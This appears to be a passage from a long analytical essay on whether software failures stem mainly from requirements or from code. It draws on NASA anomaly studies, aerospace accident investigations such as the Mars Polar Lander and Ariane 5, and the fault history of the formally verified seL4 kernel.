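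Coding faults, requirements faults and data problems together caused 82–86% of the problems in each release. Only about 75 of the change requests (3%) came from software in orbit, and coding faults caused 53% of those. Coding faults also caused almost half of the safety-critical failures, which made up less than 9% of the total.

Evaluating the clustering claim requires this kind of comparison, which uses the same project and the same fault types before and after testing. The share of requirements faults was lower in orbit than during development and testing, while the shares of coding, design and integration faults were higher. One possible reason is that the project's analysts were good at finding requirements faults early. Analysis found more faults than testing did for every type except coding faults, where testing found 50% and analysis found 39%.

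The study probably undercounts requirements errors because it included a change request only if somebody had reported that software did not conform to a requirement. Software that met every written requirement and still did something harmful might never have produced such a request. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2013) explain that a failure is a departure from required behavior, whereas anomalies also include behavior that merely surprises an operator. They count potential failures as well as observed ones, so many of their "failures" are problems that people found before anything went wrong.

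Of all the change requests on the same mission, 39% led to changes in requirements only, 33% to changes in code only, and 14% to both. Engineers therefore changed requirements in 53% of cases and code in 47%. This 53% and the 53% for coding faults in orbit are both correct, but they measure different things in different sets of reports.

Interface faults further complicate the comparison with Lutz. When Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill compare early and late faults, they group interface and integration faults with coding faults, and find that this group's share is close to or higher than that of requirements and design faults. The usual summary of Lutz's study groups interface errors with requirements errors instead. If a programmer sends a value in the wrong format because two teams never agreed on one, the mistake adds to the coding group in the first case and the requirements group in the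 second, so it supports opposite conclusions.

Single-cause labels also leave out contributing causes when a failure required several things to go wrong. *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2009) found in two large case studies that individual failures often resulted from multiple faults spread throughout the system. Lutz and Mikulski found a similar problem when an anomaly had more than one fix. In one case, a team first changed a procedure to avoid a dangerous situation and later updated the software to handle it. They suggest a practical rule for such cases, such as recording the first fix, but under that rule a gap in the software can be counted as a procedural change.

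If the 53% figure is right, formal proof could have prevented up to about half of this mission's failures in orbit. If it had prevented that many, the rest would all have had causes other than coding. Lutz and Mikulski's data suggest that proof could have prevented a smaller share. Only 24 of their 189 critical flight reports led to changes in the flight software's code or design without a new requirement, although the ground software may have contained more coding mistakes.

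Lutz and Mikulski note that results from outside spaceflight are also divided. Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from a released product and found that about half involved requirements, most often missing ones. In a study that stopped before operations, Leszak and colleagues found that implementation defects took up 75% of the effort. These two results don't directly contradict each other, because effort and number of defects are different measures.

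### Records sorted in other ways

Some well-known NASA fault studies don't sort faults by origin, so they can't show how many came from requirements. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classifies faults by how they behave. "Bohrbugs" are easy to isolate and remove during testing. "Mandelbugs" seem to behave chaotically, and retrying the operation may work. Some Mandelbugs are "aging-related", which means they become more likely to cause failures the longer the software runs. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of fault repairs and mitigations in space mission system* (Alonso, Grottke and colleagues, 2013), studied what the missions did about the faults.

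A Mandelbug can come from a coding mistake or a missing requirement. If software fails only when two messages arrive in an unusual order, the programmer may have mishandled an order that the specification covers, or nobody may have specified what should happen. A high share of Mandelbugs is therefore not evidence for or against the clustering claim. It is still a reason to value proof, because testers may never produce the order that triggers the failure.

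*A case history of International Space Station requirement faults* sorts the requirement faults of three space station software components into detailed types, which helps engineers see which mistakes recur. Because it counts only requirement faults, it can't show what share of all faults they make up.

Newer NASA data has also appeared. The Shape of Code post discusses a recent paper by Nafreen, Shi and Fiondella, which models how developers discover and resolve defects of differing severity. Such a model needs dates and severity ratings, but not information about whether a defect began in the requirements or the code.

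Severity ratings are coarse. All 199 flight reports in Lutz and Mikulski's 2004 study had a top rating of some kind, but they described very different events. In 27 of them, the team fixed nothing. Eight of these were false alarms, in which the software had behaved correctly and an operator had expected something else. Another five had no fix because the mission had been lost. A false alarm and a report from a lost spacecraft count equally in the total.

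## Accident and incident investigations

Most anomaly reports describe problems that a mission survived. Accident investigations cover far fewer events, but investigators examine each one in more depth and sometimes find the document from which a requirement disappeared.

### Fifty-five incidents

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* categorizes 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites. They included every incident they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might have changed the outcome. Each incident also had to involve a death, a lost mission, lost time or revenue, or a serious close call. Spacecraft account for 31 of the incidents, launch vehicles and aircraft for eight each, and missiles for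 two. The other six are well-known medical and commercial cases, such as the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine.

The teams answered the same questions about every incident:

| Question | "Yes" answers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did the software give wrong output, rather than none? | 47 | 85% |
| Could adding code have prevented the incident? | 22 | 40% |
| Was it a conventional programming error? | 10 | 18% |
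| Was it unforeseeable with reasonable effort? | 9 | 16% |
| Was a compiler, language, tool or operating system at fault? | 0 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives 16% for programming errors, but its incident table marks ten, or 18%. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin on the same data, also gives 18%.

The 85% matters for formal proof because "the program never crashes" is easy to specify and means the same thing for almost any program, but ruling out wrong output requires someone to specify the right output for each system. The zero in the last row means a verified compiler would have prevented none of these incidents.

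Of the 55 incidents, 45 (82%) were not programming errors, which could be cited as evidence that failures cluster in requirements. But in 24 of those 45, the teams didn't find missing code either. Prokop places the origin of six of the 24 in operators' commands, six in stored data, one in sensor input and 11 in the program's existing logic. Prokop also deliberately leaves root causes to later studies, noting that in every case one could say the software did exactly what somebody had programmed it to do. So neither 40% nor 82% is the share of incidents that began with a bad requirement.

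### Missing code and missing requirements

Prokop doubts that missing code amounts to missing requirements, an interpretation that would attribute 40% of the incidents to the requirements phase. In practice, people write requirements in far less detail than would have been needed to prevent many of these errors. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots had to follow their tankers back to Hawaii. Prokop asks whether somebody should have written a requirement to consider the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

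A more general requirement would also have worked. If the specification says that navigation must work at every longitude, an attempted proof will fail at 180 degrees even if nobody has thought about the date line. The F-22 software lacked code to handle this case, but the general requirement that called for it may well have been obvious to everyone.

Prokop also marks Gemini 3 as missing code, but the capsule landed 84 km short in 1965 because it generated less lift than wind-tunnel tests had predicted. A proof based on the predicted lift would have succeeded without preventing the short landing.

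The question about adding code is also hard to apply consistently. In 1999, a wrong constant in a data file ruined a Titan rocket's mission. In 2015, an Airbus A400M crashed on a test flight because a file of engine parameters was missing. In 2023, a corrupted database file took down NOTAM, the system that sends notices to pilots, and led to flight cancellations. Code that checked the data before using it might have helped in all three cases, but Prokop, who calls these judgments subjective, marks only the NOTAM outage as missing code.

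The choice of incidents also affects the total. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) used an earlier set of 47 incidents and marked 17 of them (36%) as missing code. Five of the eight incidents added later also got that label, which raised the share to 40%.

### Leveson's five losses

Nancy Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* looks for the causes that Prokop set aside. It examines five cases: the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the SOHO solar observatory in 1998 (operators regained contact after four months), and the Mars Climate Orbiter, the Mars Polar Lander and a Milstar satellite in 1999. Leveson concludes that in every case except perhaps Milstar, the software did what its designers intended and its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Making such software more reliable would not help, because it would still follow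 the wrong requirements.

Leveson blames this partly on how people write specifications. Specifications describe what software should do in normal conditions but rarely what it must never do, and industry practice often forbids negative requirements. But a safety requirement is usually easiest to state as a negative, such as "never shut down the engines in the air".

In the Milstar case, an engineer entered the wrong constant for a filter in the rocket's guidance system. The filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero, so the rocket lost control and left the satellite in a useless orbit. A separate team had checked the software before launch, but with default values instead of the constants used in flight. A proof of the filter's code would also have missed the error unless it covered the actual data file.

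The Mars Climate Orbiter fits Leveson's conclusion less well than Leveson suggests. The spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere because ground software reported thruster data in English units and the navigators took them as metric. Accounts differ on why. According to *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the contractor supplied English units "rather than the specified metric units". Leveson also cites a magazine article by James Oberg, who claimed that NASA's JPL never specified the units.

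The developers' account, which Leveson quotes, is the most detailed. They had reused software from an earlier orbiter and replaced its thruster equation with the manufacturer's new equation, which was in English units. The old equation included a conversion factor of 4.45, but it was hard to see in the formula and nobody noticed it, so they didn't include one in the new equation. The interface specification required metric units throughout. If Young or the developers are right, the software violated its specification, which is the kind of error verification is meant to catch.

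Testing missed the error because whoever calculated the expected results by hand had made the same mistake. A proof might have missed it too. Software usually handles numbers without units, so someone would have had to state the units of the manufacturer's equation as an assumption. The proof would have failed and exposed the missing factor if they had stated English units, but it would have succeeded on a false assumption if they had stated metric units.

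These cases also involved problems other than requirements. The orbiter's navigators saw strange values within a week of starting to use the repaired thruster files, months before the loss, but they raised their concerns only informally. Leveson finds similar lapses in communication in most of the other cases, and complacency in all five. Leveson also complains that several accident reports blamed the software without investigating its development, which makes it harder to say where the errors began.

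### How the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander as planned on December 3, 1999, just before it entered the Martian atmosphere, and never heard from it again. The lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless expresses little doubt about the probable cause, a premature engine shutdown, while conceding that the lack of data leaves other explanations possible. The sequence would have been:

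1. About 1,500 meters up, with the lander still on its parachute, the three legs unfold. Each has a magnetic sensor that is supposed to signal contact with the ground, but the jolt of unfolding briefly sets it off.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row set a stored flag to "true". A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always does this, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds may.
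3. The false signal ends, but the flag stays "true" because the software never resets it.
4. At 40 meters, the software checks for broken sensors and rejects any that is signaling touchdown at that moment. The sensor now reads correctly, so it passes.
5. The software is now allowed to act on a touchdown. It finds a healthy sensor and a "true" flag, and shuts down the engines. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour).

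Engineers later tested a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, by unfolding its legs twice in Mars-like temperatures. Both times, at least one sensor gave a false signal that lasted long enough to have shut down the engines.

The system-level requirements contained a sentence that should have prevented this. They required the software to start sampling the sensors before entry, to keep the processor's workload constant, but added that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". Engineers later changed the height to 40 meters. According to JPL, the software requirements specification included everything from that list of system requirements except the sentence restricting use of the data. The programmers may therefore have seen no reason to reset the flag, and the testers had no such requirement to test. The correction in the 2001 lander's software is a single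 line that sets the flag to "false" on every pass.

People had several other chances to find the fault. A test on June 16, 1997, showed the false signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. They fixed the wiring but didn't unfold the legs again. Engineers also tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on. It handled this correctly, which gave them some confidence that it worked.

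After NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, more than 50 senior JPL experts listed ways the lander could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. They dropped that concern after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The fault was finally discovered when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

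### Which proof would have caught it

A proof would have examined the lander's actual code instead of the contractor's description of it. Whether that would have helped depends on what the engineers tried to prove:

| Property to prove | Result for the software that flew |
|---|---|
| The software responds to two touchdown readings in a row from a good sensor, as the software requirements say | Probably succeeds, because the requirements don't say when the readings must occur |
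| Sensor data never shut down the engines above 40 meters | Succeeds, because the software waits until 40 meters to act |
| Apart from the check for broken sensors, readings from above 40 meters never influence the shutdown | Fails, and exposes the stored flag |
| The engines run until touchdown, assuming that sensors signal only on the ground | Succeeds, but the assumption is false |
| The engines run until touchdown, assuming that sensors may also signal briefly when the legs unfold | Fails, and exposes the stored flag |

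Verification normally checks software against the software requirements (the property in the first row), and a proof of that property would probably have given the engineers false confidence. Verification might still have helped them indirectly, because stating the property precisely requires someone to specify which two readings count. If they had specified "the two most recent", the proof would have failed.

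The second and third rows are both reasonable readings of the sentence omitted from the software requirements, because "use" of the data can mean acting on it or processing it at all. The third would have caught the fault even if nobody knew about the false signals, whereas the last property in the table requires the people writing the assumptions to have heard about the 1997 test. But somebody would have had to formalize the system requirements, including the omitted sentence, and choose the stricter meaning of "use".

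Testing could also have found the error. JPL notes that a simple unit test would have caught it if the software requirements had included protection against these signals. Leaving out that one sentence made both proof and testing less likely to find the error.

Sources describe this fault differently. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss to a missing line of code. Prokop's earlier paper describes protective logic that developers intended to include but that was "not correctly implemented", while the later one classifies the loss as missing code triggered by sensor input, not as a programming error. Leveson emphasizes that the software requirements never described the false signals. These accounts are compatible, but the most informative description is that the specification failed to capture a requirement, because that requirement was already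 written down one level above the software specification.

### Ariane 5 under four headings

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its inertial reference software, which tracks the rocket's motion, came from Ariane 4. The software converted a horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 4 never reached that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion overflowed, and the main and backup computers both shut down, as their designers had intended for such an error.

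Prokop classifies this as a programming error with no missing code, although the missing overflow check is itself missing code. Calling it a programming error is defensible because programmers are supposed to protect conversions against overflow, and Leveson agrees that the language they used made such checks simple.

Leveson puts more weight on what happened before anyone reused the program. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements and specifications, for reasons that the accident report doesn't give. Reviewers therefore had little chance of noticing that the old limit on velocity no longer held. The calculation produced meaningful results only before liftoff, but Ariane 4 had kept it running in flight so that a launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5's countdown worked differently and couldn't use this feature.

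The same explosion could therefore count as a programming error (the unprotected conversion), missing code (the absent check), a false assumption (the velocity limit) or a wrong requirement (running the function after liftoff). Trying to prove that the conversion never overflows doesn't settle which one it was, because the result depends on the velocity limit engineers assume. The proof succeeds with Ariane 4's limit but no longer applies when the software moves to a faster rocket. If engineers use Ariane 5's trajectory or set no limit, the proof fails and reveals the problem.

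Moving Ariane 5 from programming errors to missing code would barely affect Prokop's totals. Programming errors would fall from 18% to 16%, and missing code would rise from 40% to 42%. Changing the rule would have a larger effect, because other incidents among the ten programming errors also involve software that worked until conditions went beyond a limit:

- In 1991, a Patriot missile battery had been running for about 100 hours, and rounding errors had put its clock off by 0.34 seconds. In that time the incoming Scud missile traveled about 570 meters, so the battery looked for it in the wrong place. The Scud killed 28 soldiers.
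- In 2020, Amazon added capacity to one of its cloud services and exceeded the number of threads that the operating system allowed, which caused a cascading outage.

If all three count as false assumptions about operating conditions, seven of the 55 incidents (13%) remain programming errors. In Leveson's set of five, reclassifying one case changes the result by 20 percentage points.

Whether a failure counts as wrong output or no output depends on which part of the system one considers. Prokop classifies Ariane 5 as wrong output, which is true of the rocket's steering, but the inertial computers, where the failure began, had shut down.

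### Hindsight and selection

Prokop's most recent incidents, from 2023, include the loss of Hakuto-R, a lunar lander built by ispace. It crashed after its altitude data were invalidated during the descent. Prokop classifies it the same way as the Mars Polar Lander in every category: wrong output, missing code, a problem that began with sensor input, and a failure that people could have foreseen. But the two landers needed nearly opposite protection. The Mars Polar Lander's software acted on a signal that it should have ignored, while Hakuto-R descended without altitude data that it needed. A general requirement to reject doubtful readings would have suited the Mars lander much better than Hakuto-R, so the "missing code" label they share does not tell an engineer which code to add.

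After an accident, it is easy to write the requirement that would have prevented it. The teams asked whether adding code could have averted each incident, so they could count a gap as missing code even if no reasonable engineer would have foreseen it. Prokop tries to correct for this by marking nine of the 22 missing-code incidents as unforeseeable, but foreseeability is also difficult to judge.

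One of the nine is the 2012 crash of a Red Wings Tu-204 airliner, which killed five of the eight crew members. The thrust reversers could deploy only if both main landing gears were compressed at the same time, which did not happen when the plane landed on a snowy runway in a crosswind. When the pilots selected maximum reverse, the engines increased their forward thrust instead. The Lufthansa accident at Warsaw had exposed a very similar assumption 19 years earlier. The Tu-204's designers may not have known about the published investigation report on that accident, but the problem seems to have been foreseeable.

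Selection probably has a stronger effect than hindsight. All but eight of the 55 incidents involved death, injury, a lost vehicle, an early end to a mission or a close call with one of these outcomes. A coding error that testers found and fixed in the laboratory would not normally be in the set. If testing is better at catching coding errors than requirements errors, that alone would raise the share of requirements errors among the incidents. The set also leaves out missions that had no incident, so it can't show how often either kind of error leads to an accident.

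The Mars Polar Lander contained a fault that no count of accidents includes. If its main receiver had failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to the backup after a period without commands from Earth. But JPL's investigators found that the software would begin the switch only after receiving a command through the failed receiver. They considered this a design error, in a function whose requirements closely resembled those of earlier missions. An attempt to prove that the lander would always switch receivers would have failed and revealed the error. Reviews and tests before launch missed it, and investigators found it only because they were examining every possible cause of the lander's silence.

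The investigation also shows a way to limit hindsight bias. JPL's finding about the missing sentence relies on two documents that engineers wrote before the crash, one containing the requirement and one omitting it. Anyone can compare them without judging what the engineers should have foreseen. Sorting all 55 incidents this way would require each incident's original requirements documents, and Leveson found that even official accident reports often leave out how the software was developed.

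## seL4: seventeen years of a verified operating system kernel

The software in the spacecraft and accident records had been tested but not proved, whereas seL4 has a long record of what went wrong after a proof. Its developers finished proving it correct on July 29, 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, and made the code and proofs public exactly five years later. They also publish the proof's assumptions and a list of fixes with each release, so outsiders can often work out whether a fault was within the proof's scope.

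A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves device drivers and other services to ordinary programs and concentrates on keeping those programs apart. A program can act on an object, such as a block of memory, only if it has a capability for that object, which is a token the program can't forge. A small kernel isn't necessarily safe. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial systems built on microkernels.

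### What refinement means

The central theorem is that the C code refines an abstract specification. In plain terms, everything the code can do is something the specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved this using three descriptions of the kernel:

- **The abstract specification** (4,900 lines) describes what each request to the kernel does.
- **The executable specification** (13,000 lines) describes how the kernel does it, including the data structures. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
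- **The C code** (8,700 lines) is the kernel that runs.

The seL4 team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

Each proof works by matching states. Write $s$ for a state of the more detailed description, $\sigma$ for a state of the more abstract one, and $s \sim \sigma$ if the two match. The proof has to show, for every possible step:

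$$\text{if } s \sim \sigma \text{ and } s \to s', \text{ then some } \sigma' \text{ satisfies } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } s' \sim \sigma'$$

If the two descriptions start in matching states, they therefore always match. The proof puts no limits on what the programs running on the kernel do, so it covers malicious ones too. It also shows that, as long as the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer.

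Refinement allows a specification to leave choices open. In 2009, the abstract specification let the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread that was ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. This was a weak requirement, since a kernel that always idled would have met it. The executable specification required the kernel to favor high-priority threads, and the C code provably followed it. But if the developers had got the priority rule backwards in the executable specification, checking it against the abstract specification would not have exposed the mistake.

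Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's objection that such a proof leaves the code with exactly the bugs the specification has. They reply that the abstract specification is easier to reason about than the C code and a third of its size when both are in the same notation. This difference in size is a counterexample to Turner's 1979 assumption that a specification must be about as long as the program, though the specification's 4,900 lines are still a lot for anybody to compare with what they want.

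### Proving that the specification is secure

Later theorems are much closer to what users need. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs of integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn data without permission). Someone who doubts the abstract specification can judge whether these shorter statements match what users need.

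The team only had to prove integrity for the abstract specification, because refinement carries the result down to the C code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for the original correctness proof. Confidentiality was harder, because refinement doesn't preserve it automatically. If the specification allows the kernel to return either 0 or 1, code that always returns one bit of another program's password is still a valid refinement. The team therefore had to remove the choices that programs could observe, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

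In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler translated the C correctly. They later added another proof, an automatic check that the binary (the machine code that runs) matches the C. It covers 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. According to microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture to have this check.

The processor and the build settings determine which theorems apply. On 64-bit Arm, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished the confidentiality proof only in August 2026, after functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. Versions that run on several processor cores, and those that use Intel's virtualization features, remain unverified. Andronick, in *V ⋁ ¬V?*, warns that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, and that building on a verified configuration doesn't make a whole system secure,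 since someone still has to set up the permissions correctly.

### Bugs found on the way to the proof

In *8,700 LoC 1 Microkernel 0 Bugs*, Heiser (2009) reports 16 bugs found during testing and, during verification, 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. These add up to 476, but the slide gives a total of 460. According to the 2009 paper, early users found 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144, so Heiser's 160 appears to include the 16.

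The counts for the specification and design also differ slightly:

| Bugs | Heiser's slides | Klein and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| C code, found before verification | 16 | 16 |
| C code, found by verification | 144 (after removing the overlap) | 144 |
| Design and specification | about 300 | about 250 |
| Total | about 460 | about 410 |

Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one while proving that the two matched. About half of the changes related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. More than 60% of the bugs were in the specification or the design, not in the C code.

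The specification bugs were also more serious conceptual errors than the C bugs. They included missing checks on what a program passes to the kernel, and side effects that broke a rule the rest of the kernel relied on. The C bugs were mostly typos, misreadings of the specification, and code that a programmer had forgotten to update. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of C checked for a null value instead. Mistakes like this could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

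So proof can expose many specification errors before anybody relies on the software, which is strong evidence that it does more than copy the specification's mistakes into the code. It exposed them in seL4 because the team wrote the abstract specification partly independently of the design, and the proof failed wherever the two disagreed. The 150 or so specification bugs it found were therefore ones that conflicted with something else, and nobody knows how many other bugs the specification contained.

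A disagreement between the code and the specification also doesn't show that the specification misstated what users needed. While verifying the C code, the team made 34 changes to the specifications to add limits such as the maximum size of an identifier. The old specifications had required more than the C code could deliver, so the team weakened them.

Comparing 16 with 444 is not a fair test of testing against proof. Heiser lists two months of debugging and testing against 12 person-years of verifying the kernel, and the proof came later, so it could not have found the 16. More testing would surely have found more bugs. Still, Klein and colleagues were surprised by how many simple typos remained in an executable specification that they had tested relatively well.

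### What the proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults can still occur:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its starting state. The matching argument needs the kernel to start in a state that matches the specification, so a fault here could undermine everything after it.
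- **Hardware:** the processor works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Cache and address-translation management:** a processor keeps fast copies of recently used memory and of recent address translations. The proofs assume that the code for managing these copies is correct, and that using it doesn't affect the kernel's behavior.
- **Direct memory access:** some devices write to memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that a system has no such devices or that they behave, so somebody has to verify their drivers too.
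- **Timing channels:** the confidentiality proof assumes that its model includes every way for information to travel. The developers know that this is false, because a program can learn things from how long an operation takes.

The confidentiality theorem is still useful under the last assumption, but it covers only the channels in the model. The Foundation also concedes that one argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory is less rigorous than the rest, because the proof checker doesn't force the developers to list every necessary condition. It tells worried readers to focus on these assumptions rather than on the proof checker.

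Assembly and boot code belong to place (d), faulty software outside the proof. Hardware, devices and timing belong to (c), false beliefs about the world. Cache management can belong to either, as a 2026 crash showed.

### A crash in a verified kernel

On July 22, 2026, the developers fixed a critical fault that affected verified configurations on 32-bit Arm and had been in every previous version. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes how a program could trigger it:

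1. The program maps a frame, which means giving a block of physical memory an address that the program can use.
2. It maps a page table, the structure that the processor uses to look up such addresses.
3. It unmaps the page table. The frame no longer has a working address, but the program still holds a capability for it that is out of date.
4. Using this stale capability, the program asks the kernel for cache maintenance on the frame, for example to write the cached copy back to main memory.
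5. The kernel doesn't check whether the frame still has a working address, and goes ahead.
6. The processor raises a fault in the middle of the kernel's own code, and the whole system crashes.

Any program with the authority to take the first three steps could do this. Systems built with seL4's two standard frameworks, Microkit and CAmkES, don't give their components that authority, so the fault was less exposed than its severity suggests.

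Under the 2009 theorem, the kernel never crashes as long as the proof's assumptions are true. One of them, that cache maintenance doesn't affect the kernel's behavior, was false in this case, so the theorem still holds. That assumption is true only if the kernel uses cache maintenance operations correctly. The Foundation's list includes this condition, but the proof didn't check it, and the kernel didn't meet it here.

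The proof could have caught this bug without a full model of the cache. In 2009, Klein and colleagues said that they relied on traditional testing for cache operations, and suggested getting more assurance by adding assertions to the model, which are conditions the proof must show are always true. If they had added the assertion "cache maintenance applies only to frames that have a working address", the proof would have failed, and the failure would have led them to the stale capability. The assumption was a rule for using the hardware rather than an unknowable fact about the physical world, but nobody had yet turned it into something to prove.

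The crash is hard to assign to just one of the five places. It belongs to (c) because the developers were wrong about how an instruction behaves. But the missing check might equally belong in the verified C code. The team had proved that the code did nothing the abstract specification ruled out, so in that case the specification must have lacked the check too, and the crash would also count under (b), a specification that doesn't capture the requirement. The Foundation attributes the crash to a verification assumption, which fits (c) best.

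### A register leak and a worse flaw elsewhere

Release 16.0.0 also fixed a leak in context switching, which is how the kernel saves one thread's registers and loads another's. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, where guest operating systems run on top of the kernel, the kernel failed to keep the PAR_EL1 register separate between threads. If a guest's thread wrote to the register and the kernel then switched to another thread that changed it, the first thread could read back the wrong value when it resumed. The Foundation rated the fault medium severity. Again the fault affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that context switching is correct.

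On 64-bit Arm, the leak had existed since version 9.0.0. Proofcraft completed the integrity proof for that architecture in April 2025. For more than a year afterwards, users had a kernel with a proof that no thread could change another's data without permission, although this was untrue for one register. Faulty switching code belongs to (d).

The worst of the three security faults did not affect any verified configuration. On 64-bit x86 processors, a malicious guest and the program managing it could, working together, make the kernel jump to an address they chose and run their code with full control of the machine. The fault had been present since version 13.0.0, which introduced support for 64-bit guests.

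### The same pattern in earlier releases

The previous release with security fixes, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), lists only one, a crash in Intel virtualization that any thread with two common kinds of capability could trigger. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) lists none. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three, two of which involved the cache:

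| Release | Fault | Affects verified configurations? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash with virtualization on several Arm cores | No | (d) |
| 13.0.0 | Crash in cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm | No | (d) |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not written to main memory on some Arm platforms | Possibly | (c) or (d) |
| 14.0.0 | Crash in Intel virtualization | No | (d) |
| 16.0.0 | Crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm | Yes | (c), possibly (b) |
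| 16.0.0 | Register leak between threads on Arm | Yes | (d) |
| 16.0.0 | Guest takes over the kernel through Intel virtualization | No | (d) |

The 64-bit Arm crash in 2024 was closely related to the one in 2026. A program could ask for cache maintenance on memory it had no permission to write to, and the kernel would fault. The developers fixed this and correctly noted that the fault did not affect 32-bit Arm. But the 32-bit version already contained the stale-capability crash, which went unfixed for another two years.

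The cleared-memory fault conflicted with the specification more directly. The kernel fills a frame with zeros before reusing it, but on some Arm platforms the zeros didn't reach main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The Foundation said this broke functional correctness in the sense that a cleared frame might not look cleared. A forum post, *Sel4test CACHEFLUSH0004 failure*, describes what looks like the same problem. A user ran seL4's test suite on a 64-bit Arm machine, and a location that should have held zero still held the test's marker value, C0FFEE. The developers' automatic runs of that test had passed on every platform they used.

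Four of the seven faults were in unverified configurations. The other three involved cache management or context switching, which the proofs assume correct. This fits the clustering claim if "assumptions" includes all code that a proof takes as given. It gives very little support to the narrower claim that the remaining failures come from requirements and specifications, since at most one of the seven counts as a specification error.

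The developers' choice of where to look for faults may have influenced these numbers. They say that release 16.0.0 focused on validating assumptions and improving checks in unverified code. For release 17.0.0, released later in 2026, they audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and they thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

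Even so, users and testers have found no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations. Such a configuration has only about 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code on Arm. This code is harder to get right because it deals directly with hardware, so the proof may not explain the whole difference in defects. The Foundation's word "small" no longer fits, given the crash it rated as critical in July 2026.

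### Has anyone found an error in the abstract specification?

The zero in the Foundation's record covers only mismatches between the code and the specification, so it can't be used to answer this question. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't capture.

None of the release notes from 13.0.0 to 16.0.0 identifies a fix as correcting an error in the abstract specification, though some fixes besides the one for the cache crash may have done so.

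The clearest example comes from the confidentiality proof. The team proved in 2009 that the kernel matched its specification. When they later tried to prove confidentiality, they found that the scheduler's decisions could carry information between parts of a system that were supposed to be isolated, and they had to change the scheduler. They also found many other channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. They dealt with most of these by adding conditions on how users must configure the system. Klein and colleagues don't regard the channels as defects in the code, which is reasonable because the 2009 specification didn't require confidentiality. But that specification was too weak for anyone who needed confidentiality.

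A fault fixed in release 14.0.0 may be another example. After a particular sequence of thread switches, the kernel could restore old values to a guest operating system's timer registers, undoing changes made by the program that managed the guest. Two engineers found this independently while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm, a year after Proofcraft had proved functional correctness for that architecture. Integrity proofs reason about the abstract specification, so the specification probably allowed the same behavior. The Foundation doesn't say whether the mistake was in the specification or in the unproved functions that access the registers.

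The kernel also differed from its documentation in smaller ways. Before release 14.0.0, a call that sets a thread's scheduling parameters checked less strictly than the reference manual described. If the call was part of a verified configuration, the abstract specification had the same lenient checks, and only the manual was correct.

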